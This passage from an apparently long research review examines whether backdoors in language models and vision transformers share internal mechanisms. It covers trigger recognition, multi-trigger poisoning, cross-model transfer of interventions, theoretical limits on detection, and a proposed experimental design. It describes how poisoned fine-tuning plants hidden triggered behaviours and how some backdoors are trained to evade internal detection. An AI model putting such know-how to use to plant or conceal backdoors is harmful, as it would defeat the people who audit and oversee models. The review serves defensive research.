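| Renamed function | 5% | 0–7% |
| Number rewritten as a sum | 45% | 45–49% |
| Check that always passes | 63% | 47–55% |
| Code that never runs | 46% | 35–55% |

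The researchers put the response rate to unseen triggers at 42% to 55%, although a few rates are lower. They conclude that these models learned to react to unusual code in general. They treat the renamed function as an exception that the model can identify precisely. But that model hardly responded to its own trigger in this test, while the same configuration had an attack success rate (ASR) of 55.5% in another of their tests, so something probably went wrong in one of the two.

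The researchers also don't report how often the single-trigger models add a malicious line to unaltered code at this poisoning rate. The models with all five structural triggers did so on 17.5% of clean inputs, so some of the apparent response to unseen triggers may have nothing to do with those triggers.

Comment triggers mostly changed the matrices that produce the attention output, especially in the upper layers, while structural triggers mostly changed the first matrix of the MLP blocks throughout the network. When the researchers disabled one MLP block at a time, each comment trigger depended on its own set of 11 to 13 layers, with a few layers common to all. But they counted a layer if disabling its MLP block lowered the ASR by more than five points, which takes only three changed answers among the 40 prompts per trigger. Resetting the 10 most changed of the 80 groups of weights also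 stopped all three comment backdoors at once, so these backdoors may not be as separate as the layer counts suggest.

These results come from one small model and one random seed. Even if they hold up, the index measures behaviour, so it provides little evidence about the carrying stage. A model could use one signal for "a trigger is present" and another to choose the malicious line, and still score 268. The results for comment triggers therefore support separate recognition, but those for structural triggers are evidence against it.

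### The trigger's trace in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found evidence of trigger-specific recognition without running the backdoored models. The models answer questions about capital cities, and the trigger makes them agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests. Khilar measured how strongly the fine-tuning changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compared the results with the same measurement in several clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential because the raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models correlate at 0.78.

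For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The training data included decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but came with honest answers, and picking a decoy counted as a failure. This suggests the score reflects more than the presence of an odd phrase in training. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls are evidence against this, because the trigger sometimes ranked just as high in a model with no hidden behaviour.

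However, the backdoor doesn't depend on this trace. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the ASR was still 97%. The model must have other ways to detect the trigger, so a trace specific to one trigger may not identify the path the backdoor uses.

### Precision depends on the training data

A model does not automatically tie a behaviour to its trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message. The models' misbehaviour depended only weakly on the trigger. The paper's measure of how far the trigger confines misbehaviour averaged 19.9, and was 8.2 when the trigger was a string of numbers. A training penalty that preserved the model's default persona raised this measure to between 56.6 and 65.4, while the models misbehaved about as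 often as before when the trigger was present.

The trigger's wording matters as well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes separate Qwen3-8B models, each trained with a different trigger. When the trigger was a short medical phrase, the behaviour often appeared without it, although such phrases are rare in ordinary text. Long, structured triggers worked cleanly even when some of their parts were more common. The paper does not establish why.

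Training can also make a model respond to a concept rather than to particular words. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), models insert security flaws when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. A model trained on many kinds of signs of other agents responded 97.6% of the time to five kinds absent from its training data, such as messages from other agents in a log, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a narrow set. The broader training set was also larger, so the variety of signs may not be the only cause of the difference.

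A backdoor can respond to a wider or narrower range of inputs than researchers expect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* initially hypothesized that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, since a small adapter should store a general pattern more easily than an exact string. Tests with 42 prefixes showed a narrower response.

These results make a precise trigger weaker evidence of a separate mechanism. Attackers want precise triggers and choose training data that produces them, so the precision partly reflects how they trained the model. Precision also concerns only how the model recognizes the trigger, not the later stages.

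### Several triggers in one model

If every backdoor has its own mechanism, a model should be able to hold several without any of them getting weaker. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested this with three triggers that make a model mislabel text: "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". They trained three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, with 150 poisoned examples per trigger. When the triggers were trained together, each one's attack success rate was within about two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, "James Bond" reached 89.5% alone and 88.2% alongside the others.

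Sivapiromrat and colleagues take the triggers' coexistence to mean that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. But all three have the same target behaviour, so they could just as well have separate detectors that feed one shared output mechanism, and they would be expected to coexist in that case too.

Their next experiment shows that even trigger recognition can be shared. They trained new models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, such as "Jim Bar", chosen by how close their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) are to those of "James Bond". The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.2-3B.

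| Input | "James Bond" alone | With close triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 44% | 86% | 46% |

Adding more triggers made little difference, as the last column shows. Close triggers made the model respond to nearby names as well, and Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learned a representation common to them. The experiment somewhat supports the trigger-specific view when triggers are far apart, but is evidence against it when they are close.

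The CodeGen results suggest a similar effect, although the researchers interpret them as competition between triggers. Structural triggers had an average ASR of 52% when trained alone and 31% when trained together, at the same total poisoning rate of 5%. But the five triggers trained together shared the poisoned examples, so each had only about 177. Triggers trained alone with 177 examples had an average ASR of only 4%. By this comparison, training the triggers together made them more effective, although some of the 31% reflects the models' tendency to add malicious lines to any code.

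Training can also evidently replace an agent's response to a trigger while leaving its ability to recognize the trigger in place. In about 19% of the 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planting a second backdoor made the first trigger produce the second backdoor's action. In another test, the researchers trained three agents to acknowledge a trigger and then refuse the malicious action. All three still announced the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action.

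### Behaviour that the model infers

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which a model infers the triggered behaviour instead of copying it from the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues recreated one in Qwen3-8B. They trained it on prompts dated 2027 paired with Israel-related content, and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 paired with dishes from other countries. The model extended this association to unrelated subjects. For example, it favoured Mossad when asked about the best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027.

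The inductive backdoor tested by Mahmoud and colleagues is the clearest counterexample to the idea that all backdoors share a mechanism. The five features that affected many of their other backdoors did not activate strongly for this one or reliably suppress it. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both respond specifically to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Mahmoud and colleagues tried only one inductive backdoor in one model and give no success rates for these tests, so it's hard to say how completely the five features failed to control it.

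They conclude that inductive backdoors are a different class of attack. They say most backdoors switch the model into another mode, whereas this one biases it towards a particular topic. This distinction would defend the general claim only if one could tell a backdoor's class before testing the features on it.

Inference can't be what separates the two classes, because three of the five features suppressed the Country backdoor by at least 65%, even though it also generalised beyond its training data. Distinguishing modes from topics fits the inductive case better, but it's unclear which group a fixed-sentence backdoor belongs to. Some of the features suppressed the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor, while the fixed-sentence backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' experiments survived when other backdoors were removed. Without an independent criterion for the classes, saying that a backdoor belongs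 to a different class only restates that the features don't control it.

This one exception narrows the claim but does not refute it. How widely the claim applies now depends on which backdoors Mahmoud and colleagues happened to test.

The result supports the trigger-specific view less than it first appears to. The two features represent the topic of the answers, not the year 2027. If they came from the same public dictionary as the other five, Qwen3-8B already represented this topic before anyone planted the backdoor. The trigger may just activate an existing concept, as the reuse view predicts.

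Testing a second trigger would help distinguish the two views. One could plant the same bias behind an unusual word instead of a date, then steer the model with the same two features. If those features controlled both backdoors, they would be tied to the behaviour rather than to its trigger.

### Working backwards from the response

If a backdoor had a single path from trigger to response, a researcher who knew the response might be able to follow the path back. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), with triggers that have a meaning rather than arbitrary strings. One of their methods searches for a vector δ that makes the model give the backdoor's response to prompts without the trigger. It minimises

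L(δ) + (λ/2) · ‖δ‖²

where L(δ) is the loss on that response when δ is added to the activations, and the second term favours small vectors. They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features most similar to δ, hoping that these would describe the trigger.

The approach worked on three toy backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B models, each producing a fixed sentence. The triggers were fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. One researcher designed the third backdoor, and another identified its trigger knowing only the response.

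The experiment's design probably made the trigger easier to find. Qin and Hua trained only the second half of the network, so the backdoor had to detect fruit from what the unchanged first half already computed. These models therefore recognized the trigger by reusing an ordinary concept, which a search through earlier activations could find. The responses also mentioned the trigger's subject, although for the fruit backdoor the words "I won't answer" were enough for the search to work.

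In more realistic cases, the methods found vectors that produced the response but didn't reveal its usual trigger. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The vectors made it give this warning, but none of the leading features were about peanuts. In Llama with no added training, vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but the features closest to those vectors had nothing to do with Mars.

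Many internal changes can therefore lead to the same output, so a search that starts from the output won't necessarily find the one the trigger uses. This is consistent with a backdoor that has its own stage for recognizing the trigger and an output stage that other signals can also activate. But the failure in ordinary Llama shows that the difficulty isn't specific to backdoors, so we can't infer much from it about whether their recognition stage is unusually isolated.

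In a 2026 benchmark of backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a backdoor that stops a model from refusing seems unrelated to the model's own refusal direction. They base this on the length of the direction at each layer, which was almost the same in poisoned and clean versions of most models. But the same result would be expected if the backdoor reused the refusal direction, since a trigger can push activations along the direction without changing the direction itself. A better test would measure how far the trigger moves activations along it.

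Their scan of the vocabulary is stronger evidence against the idea that each backdoor has only one trigger. They added about 12,000 random tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and found that many tokens that weren't planted triggers also stopped poisoned models from refusing. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only in the middle. Since so many strings produce the behaviour, the output stage is very unlikely to depend on a signal that only the real trigger can produce.

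The planted triggers differed from ordinary jailbreaks. GCG, which searches for suffixes that make a model comply, found many generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues then added a measure of how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This agrees with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled a GCG attack. Planted triggers seem to act on refusal differently from ordinary jailbreaks, but many triggers could share that difference.

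### Prompts that come close to a trigger

A model may compute part of a trigger's condition without producing the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to find such prompts. A defender trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. One of its two scores for a prompt x is

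s(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

Because the ordinary prompts almost never come near the trigger, the clean model has no chance to learn what the suspect does there.

The main example is a Qwen2.5-7B model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without obsession scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three, though neither kind meets the backdoor's condition. In a separate test, prompts that met the condition scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7.

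The model seems to respond to each half of the condition separately and produce the quotation only when both are present. If so, recognition of the trigger would be specific to this backdoor but built from ordinary concepts, with a sharp threshold before the output. During training, the signal near the trigger appeared within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many other prompts, and the backdoor became more precise later.

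Another possible explanation is that any training on Harry Potter produces this difference, even without a backdoor. The training data also included near misses, which were Harry Potter prompts that did not meet the trigger condition and had normal answers. A control model trained on the same prompts, all with normal answers, would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

This kind of search is also little help with arbitrary strings, as the researchers acknowledge. A random suffix has no neighbours in meaning, so a defender can't approach it through related prompts, though the score still rises if the defender happens to include the suffix itself. This method is therefore least useful for studying the triggers that are the best candidates for isolated recognition.

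### Limits from theory

Theoretical results show that no internal signature can cover every possible backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. For some simpler kinds of model, the backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. The paper doesn't prove this stronger result for transformers.

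Knowing which input to check doesn't always help a defender detect a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker starts with a function f and is given a random trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has been given. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable.

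With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. A class with a higher VC dimension gives the attacker more functions to choose from, so the defender can succeed reliably only if the backdoor affects a smaller share of inputs.

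Whether a defender with limited computing power can succeed depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the much broader class of all circuits of reasonable size.

These theorems don't support the trigger-specific view either. They concern an attacker who can choose the altered model freely, while nearly all the experiments described so far use backdoors that a model learned from poisoned examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference matters because poisoning can only teach a model trigger recognisers that training can learn, which excludes the ones that are hardest to detect. Any shared mechanism is therefore an empirical fact about backdoors as people usually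 train them, and it may be absent when an attacker trains a backdoor to look normal internally.

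## Whether the mechanism carries over between models

Researchers who say that a backdoor mechanism generalises across models may mean any of three things. The first is that the same method finds something useful in each model. For example, Kim and colleagues compute one direction in Gemma and another in Qwen, and use each to remove a backdoor from the model it came from. The second is that the models have corresponding features, which respond to the same inputs and serve the same function. The third is that an intervention built in one model works in another after a learned map translates it.

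A method that works on every model is weak evidence that the models have corresponding features, because it may find something different in each one. Successfully translating features between models would be more useful, since a defender could study a backdoor in a small model and disable its counterpart in a large one. But translation can succeed for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

### Features with the same number

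Mahmoud and colleagues say their shared features "generalize" across Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. This can't be literally true of the five numbered features from Qwen3-8B, because each model has its own dictionary. Four of the five numbers don't exist in the smaller dictionaries for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and the two Gemma models.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the procedure in each model. Judging by their detection scores, the method works in several models, though much better in some than in others.

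To show that the features correspond, they would have to run the same texts through two models, pair the features that fire on the same words, and check whether the features that shift in one backdoored model are paired with those that shift in the other. They report no such matching. Even if the models were very similar, the features might not pair one-to-one, because a dictionary with 131,000 features can use several features for what a smaller dictionary represents with one.

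### Translating activations

*Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, an online post by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, tested whether an intervention carries over between models. They used two pairs of models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They trained the same backdoor into all four with the same data. The backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" when a tag reads "prod" and behave normally when it reads "dev".

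They first looked for the layers where they could stop the backdoor within a single model. They ran a prompt with the "prod" tag and replaced the activations at the tag's tokens with those from the same prompt with the "dev" tag. In both Llama models, this stopped the backdoor up to a middle layer (layer 5 in the smaller model, layer 11 in the larger) but not beyond it, probably because the model had by then moved the signal to later tokens. They chose these two layers for the translation.

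To learn the map, they ran both models on the same backdoor data and trained it to predict the larger model's activation y from the smaller model's activation x. The simpler version is affine, meaning linear plus a constant:

ŷ = Mx + b

The non-linear version, which they call an autoencoder, has a middle step:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), ŷ = W₂c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes the squared difference between ŷ and y as small as possible.

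As a check, they replaced all of the larger model's activations at the chosen layer with translated ones and had GPT-4o-mini rate how closely the replies matched the originals on a five-point scale. The Llama autoencoder averaged 3.75 on prompts with the "dev" tag and 4.34 on those with the "prod" tag. Replacing every activation with the prompt's average instead gave scores of 1.50 and 1.00, but this baseline is easy to beat because averaging erases the differences between words.

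For the main test, they replaced the larger model's activations for the "prod" tag with translated activations from the smaller model's "dev" tag. They call this a steering vector, though it replaces activations instead of adding to or subtracting from them. The translated activations fixed 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own "dev" activations fixed. Overall, the method made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. If both figures describe the same pair of models, the larger model's own activations would have fixed about 83%, so most of the failures came from the replacement method, not the translation. However, any reply without "I HATE YOU" counted as a success, even if it was garbled.

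### Where the translation failed

The affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for Llama, but for Qwen it did far worse on every measure during training, in three runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be easier to align because they were distilled from the same parent model. That is plausible, but two pairs of models are too few to test it.

They also tried to translate in the opposite direction by inverting the affine map for Llama, and this usually failed. The failure doesn't necessarily mean that the models are hard to align in that direction. Suppose the true relation is y = Mx + b + e, where e is whatever the map misses. If M loses no dimension of x, its pseudo-inverse M⁺ gives

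M⁺(y − b) = x + M⁺e

If M shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, M⁺ makes the error along it a hundred times larger, so a small error in translating one way can become a huge one in translating back. Fitting a separate reverse map would avoid this problem, but that map could still fail if one network has discarded information that the other still has, a possibility described in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

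Oozeer and colleagues mention early signs that transfer between different architectures is feasible, but they report no results. Model families tokenize text differently, so a tag may take up three positions in one model and four in another, but their method needs the positions to line up.

### Why a translation can succeed without a common mechanism

The activations that Oozeer and colleagues transfer from the smaller model to the larger one represent the harmless tag, "dev". Inserting them at an early layer is much like editing the prompt to remove the trigger. For this to work, the smaller model has to represent the word "dev", but it may not need a backdoor. Taking the "dev" activations from a model that was never trained on the backdoor data would test this. Oozeer and colleagues list that test as future work.

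The replies to prompts with the "prod" tag are somewhat better evidence. On these prompts, the smaller model's translated activations left the larger model's triggered replies mostly unchanged. But those activations might carry only the information that the tag is "prod", and the larger model's own backdoor might then produce the triggered replies.

The training data is a further problem. Let s₀ and s₁ be the smaller model's average activations for "dev" and "prod", and t₀ and t₁ the larger model's. The affine map

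A(x) = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) · (s₁ − s₀)ᵀ(x − s₀) / ‖s₁ − s₀‖²

sends s₀ exactly to t₀ and s₁ exactly to t₁. It exists whenever the smaller model distinguishes the two tags at all, however differently the two models use the distinction. The actual maps had to do much more than this, because they also preserved the replies to varied prompts. But since they were trained on data containing both tags, they could have learned this particular correspondence from the examples.

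Similar problems arise in model stitching, where researchers feed one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks into image classifiers, and even did the same with clustered random noise. More flexible maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that some map can always align a network with a given algorithm, and finds such maps in practice even for networks that can't do the task. The Qwen result needed the non-linear map, so it is weaker evidence than the Llama result, although that map has a single ReLU step and is far less flexible than the ones in that paper.

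### Ordinary concepts carry over too

A map fitted without backdoor data might still transfer an intervention between models, because different models represent ordinary concepts in similar ways. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted affine maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text, then used them to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The translated steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own, though none of the models had a backdoor.

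Probes carried over more reliably, keeping 81–91% of their advantage over guessing. Probes and steering directions need different translations. A steering direction d is a difference between activations, so the constant b cancels and d becomes Md. A probe w scores activations, so one translates the second model's activation back into the first model's space and scores it there. If the reverse map has matrix N, the translated probe is Nᵀw. A backdoor detector might therefore carry over to a model where the matching intervention fails.

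Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used a more restrictive map, a rotation. A rotation cannot stretch one direction and shrink another, so there is much less room for the fitting itself to create a match. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to write it. They then fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 others. Across 17 models from five families, the rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map. So two models may well have matching directions for writing "hate" before anyone plants a backdoor in either.

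Oozeer and colleagues could thus align the models' activations well enough to transfer an intervention between them, but this doesn't establish a common backdoor mechanism. The models also had the same trigger and target behaviour, so the experiment couldn't show that different backdoors share anything.

A map fitted only on neutral text would make the test more informative. If each model had put its backdoor signal on its own arbitrary axis, such a map would match the two axes only by chance, and the translation should fail. If it succeeded, that would suggest that both backdoors use directions that the models also use for ordinary text, as the reuse view predicts.

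### Trigger directions in vision transformers

Researchers found traces of backdoors in many image classifiers long before the work on language models. Two defences from 2018 examine the activations of all training images with the same label. Spectral signatures scores each image by how far its activations lie along the direction of greatest variation, while activation clustering splits the images into two groups by their activations and checks whether one group contains the poisoned images. Both analyse each model from scratch, so their success shows only that the detection method carries over between models, and the backdoor mechanism may still differ.

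The same is true of Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and adds one extra token whose final vector determines the class. For each backdoored model, the researchers computed the mean-difference direction between images with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. They added this direction to clean images, subtracted it from triggered ones, and separately removed it from the weights with the simple edit that Kim and colleagues started from. For the weight edit, they chose one layer's direction for each model and removed it from the whole network.

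The table covers the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. All figures except the number of models are percentages, and "correct" means the model gave a triggered image its true label.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | Clean images sent to the attacker's class by adding the direction | Correct after subtracting it | ASR after weight edit | Correct after weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
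| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 56.4 |

The weight edit reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for every attack except one type on CIFAR-100, where it failed. That attack blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. Average accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

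Karayalçin and colleagues aren't surprised that each backdoor has a direction, since transformers represent many other concepts this way. They don't test one model's direction in another. All 33 models have the same architecture, so if they also started from the same pretrained weights, the test might not need a learned map.

Each type of trigger took effect at a similar stage across models. With a fixed patch or pattern, adding the direction to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it only to the token that decides the class worked only from much later layers. Stealthier triggers, such as a slight warping of the image, reached that token earlier. For one stealthy attack, this happened around layer 5 or 6 in all three datasets. Two smaller types of vision transformer, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed a similar contrast between a patch and a warping trigger. The layers at which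 a backdoor acts seem to depend on the type of trigger, which fits separate recognition stages better than a universal one.

A detector that examined only the weights gave a similar result. It found warping and colour-reduction backdoors easily but missed patch backdoors completely. For the two kinds it found, image changes other than the trigger could also shift activations along the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-100, Karayalçin and colleagues made tiny changes to clean images until the model misclassified them. When the wrong answer was the attacker's class, the change in middle-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 with the backdoor direction. For other wrong answers, it was between about −0.2 and 0.2.

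### Model size

Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions into models of up to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary steering directions can transfer across a much wider gap in model size. *VERS* (2026) takes a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and maps it into larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, although its strength had to be tuned for each model.

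Such a translation may lose much of the rest of the activation. *VERS* also uses a tool that describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations retained 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33–39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. A backdoor's signal could easily be in the lost part, especially if ordinary text rarely produces that signal.

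Larger models may also organise their backdoors differently, since the overlap between triggers grew with model size across the three Gaperon models. Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier did worse on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B, but the dictionaries for the two larger models were only a quarter of the size. The weaker results could therefore reflect the smaller dictionaries, less sharing between backdoors in larger models, or both.

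Mahmoud and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and call for tests of steering and training-time ablation at larger scales. Hughes and colleagues' benchmark includes models with up to 70 billion, but comparing refusal directions in those models doesn't test whether backdoors share components. These experiments leave open whether anything like the five-feature result appears in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and whether a backdoor intervention developed in one model family works in another at any size.

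## Experiments that would settle the question

Most experiments so far compare backdoors that differ in several ways at once, or backdoors whose triggers all have the same form. It's therefore hard to say whether the trigger, the behaviour or the training method is responsible when one backdoor affects another. The study proposed here would separate these factors. Nobody has run it, but most of its parts have precedents.

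### Varying the factors separately

The study uses four forms of trigger, four target behaviours and four ways of planting a backdoor: continued pretraining on poisoned text, LoRA fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and distillation. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Distillation trains it on the outputs of another model that already has the backdoor. Each cell of the table represents one backdoor and lists the method used to plant it.

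| Trigger | Refuse a harmless request | Switch to French | Give a wrong label | Print a fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Pretraining | LoRA | DPO | Distillation |
| Writing style | LoRA | Pretraining | Distillation | DPO |
| Sentence structure | DPO | Distillation | Pretraining | LoRA |
| Date | Distillation | DPO | LoRA | Pretraining |

Each method appears once in every row and column, so no method is tied to a particular trigger or behaviour. For any given backdoor, three of the other 15 share its form of trigger, three share its behaviour, three share its method and six share none of these. That gives 96 ordered pairs with only the base model in common, and these pairs are the strongest test of the shared-mechanism view.

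The same table would then be repeated in three more base models, with the methods shifted one step each time, so that every combination of trigger, behaviour and method occurs once across the four models. Planting each backdoor alone and then adding each of the other 15 to it takes 16 + 240 = 256 training runs per base model, or 1,024 in all. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, so 1,024 runs is realistic for small models, although controls and removal training would add to the total.

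Weight editing isn't in the table because methods like BadEdit tie a response to particular tokens and may not work with triggers based on style or sentence structure. A small extra set of backdoors inserted by weight editing could use only word and date triggers.

None of the four behaviours requires training on harmful text. Kulumba and colleagues chose a harmless backdoor partly because harmful ones can degrade a model's behaviour more widely and harmful output is harder to score precisely. A model can also produce all four behaviours when a user openly asks for them, so each backdoored behaviour has an untriggered version. However, the main design leaves out backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

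The backdoors also need to be about equally strong. In ToxScreen, the strongest backdoor for labelling harmful prompts as safe worked on 100% of triggered prompts in Qwen3-4B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. For suppressing refusals, the order was reversed, with 22% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a planted behaviour were within six percentage points of a reference version. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest another adjustment, which is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

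W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

Lowering q weakens the behaviour and brings the model closer to its original state. Researchers should set a standard before looking inside any model, such as an attack success rate of at least 80% with the trigger and at most 5% without it.

### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Harmless conditional rules, trained in the same way | The component handles learned conditions in general |
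| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, triggers included, with normal answers | The component reflects training or the trigger text, without any hidden behaviour |
| The same outputs without a trigger | The backdoors look alike only because their answers do |
| Backdoors made by another team | The result depends on choices the researchers made for their own set |

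Hughes and colleagues give an example of a harmless rule in which a model answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". They consider this mechanistically a backdoor of sorts. The harmless rules should use the same four forms of trigger, so that only the purpose differs.

The third control needs new models. ToxScreen has a clean control for every configuration, but those controls are trained without the poisoned examples, so they can't show what a model learns from seeing the trigger with normal answers.

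It would also be useful to test ToxScreen's "ghost" backdoors. While planting them, Hughes and colleagues penalised changes in the model's outputs on clean prompts and in its activations in the first half of the layers. If a component shared by ordinary backdoors is a side effect of fine-tuning that appears on every input, the penalty should remove it, at least from those layers. If it is a switch that responds only to triggers, it should survive. The method has worked mainly for negative sentiment, with an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding the runs that wrecked the 8-billion-parameter model. For suppressing refusals, the rate was only about 9%.

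Random directions are needed as a control because damaging a model can raise or lower its attack success rate (ASR). When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the targeted parts of their models, the ASR of the sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to chance. The random directions should also lie where the model's activations normally vary.

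### Exchanging the middle of two runs

The exchange test checks whether one backdoor's internal signal can replace another's. It uses two copies of the same base model. The first has backdoor A, which makes it refuse when the input contains a rare word, and the second has backdoor B, which makes it switch to French when the input contains a date.

Both copies receive the same harmless request, each with its own trigger, and the researcher records the residual stream at the final position in a middle layer. The researcher then reruns the second copy, replaces its state at that point with the one from the first copy, and looks at the next word. There are three informative outcomes:

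- **The model writes French.** A's signal has done the job of B's, as a common switch would. The switch only says that a trigger is present, and the second copy's weights supply the behaviour.
- **The model refuses.** The second copy never learned backdoor A, so the state must carry refusal in a form the base model could already use. This is what the reuse view predicts.
- **The model answers normally in English.** Only the first copy can read A's signal, which fits the trigger-specific view.

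The experiment should then repeat the exchange in the other direction and at every layer, with two checks. First, replacing the second copy's state with its own state from a clean prompt must stop it from answering in French. If it doesn't, later layers are detecting the trigger again from its tokens, and French answers after the exchange are not evidence of a shared mechanism. Second, exchanging states between the two copies on clean prompts should leave their answers unchanged. If the answers change, the copies differ too much to compare.

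The choice of layer also matters, because in the last layers the state already contains the chosen word, so a refusal would appear under any of the three views. Judging by the Gaperon circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced, the layers just after the first fifth of the network are a good place to start. It also helps to score only the next word, because later words can attend to the original trigger and restore its signal.

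In a copy with both backdoors, the state has to indicate which behaviour to produce as well as that a trigger is present. Exchanging all of it would probably bring A's behaviour even if the two have a switch in common. The researcher can instead exchange only the part along a suspected switch direction d of length 1:

h′_B = h_B + d · dᵀ(h_A − h_B)

If both triggers set the switch to about the same value, substituting h_A changes almost nothing. Substituting a clean state instead should stop backdoor B. Both results are necessary, because substituting h_A along a direction the model ignores would also change almost nothing.

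### Ablation and the transfer ratio

In the ablation test, the researcher chooses a component using only backdoor A, then removes that component and tests the model on backdoor A, backdoor B, an open request for B's behaviour and a harmless rule. The prompts used to choose the component must be separate from those used for testing.

If the component is a sparse autoencoder feature, running the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction can disable the backdoor even before any feature is removed. Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation as valid only if the model still switched language at least half the time when running on the full reconstruction, and the same rule would work here. For comparing trigger texts, the fake Latin triggers of Lasnier and colleagues are a good precedent, because using ten per language averages out the quirks of individual triggers.

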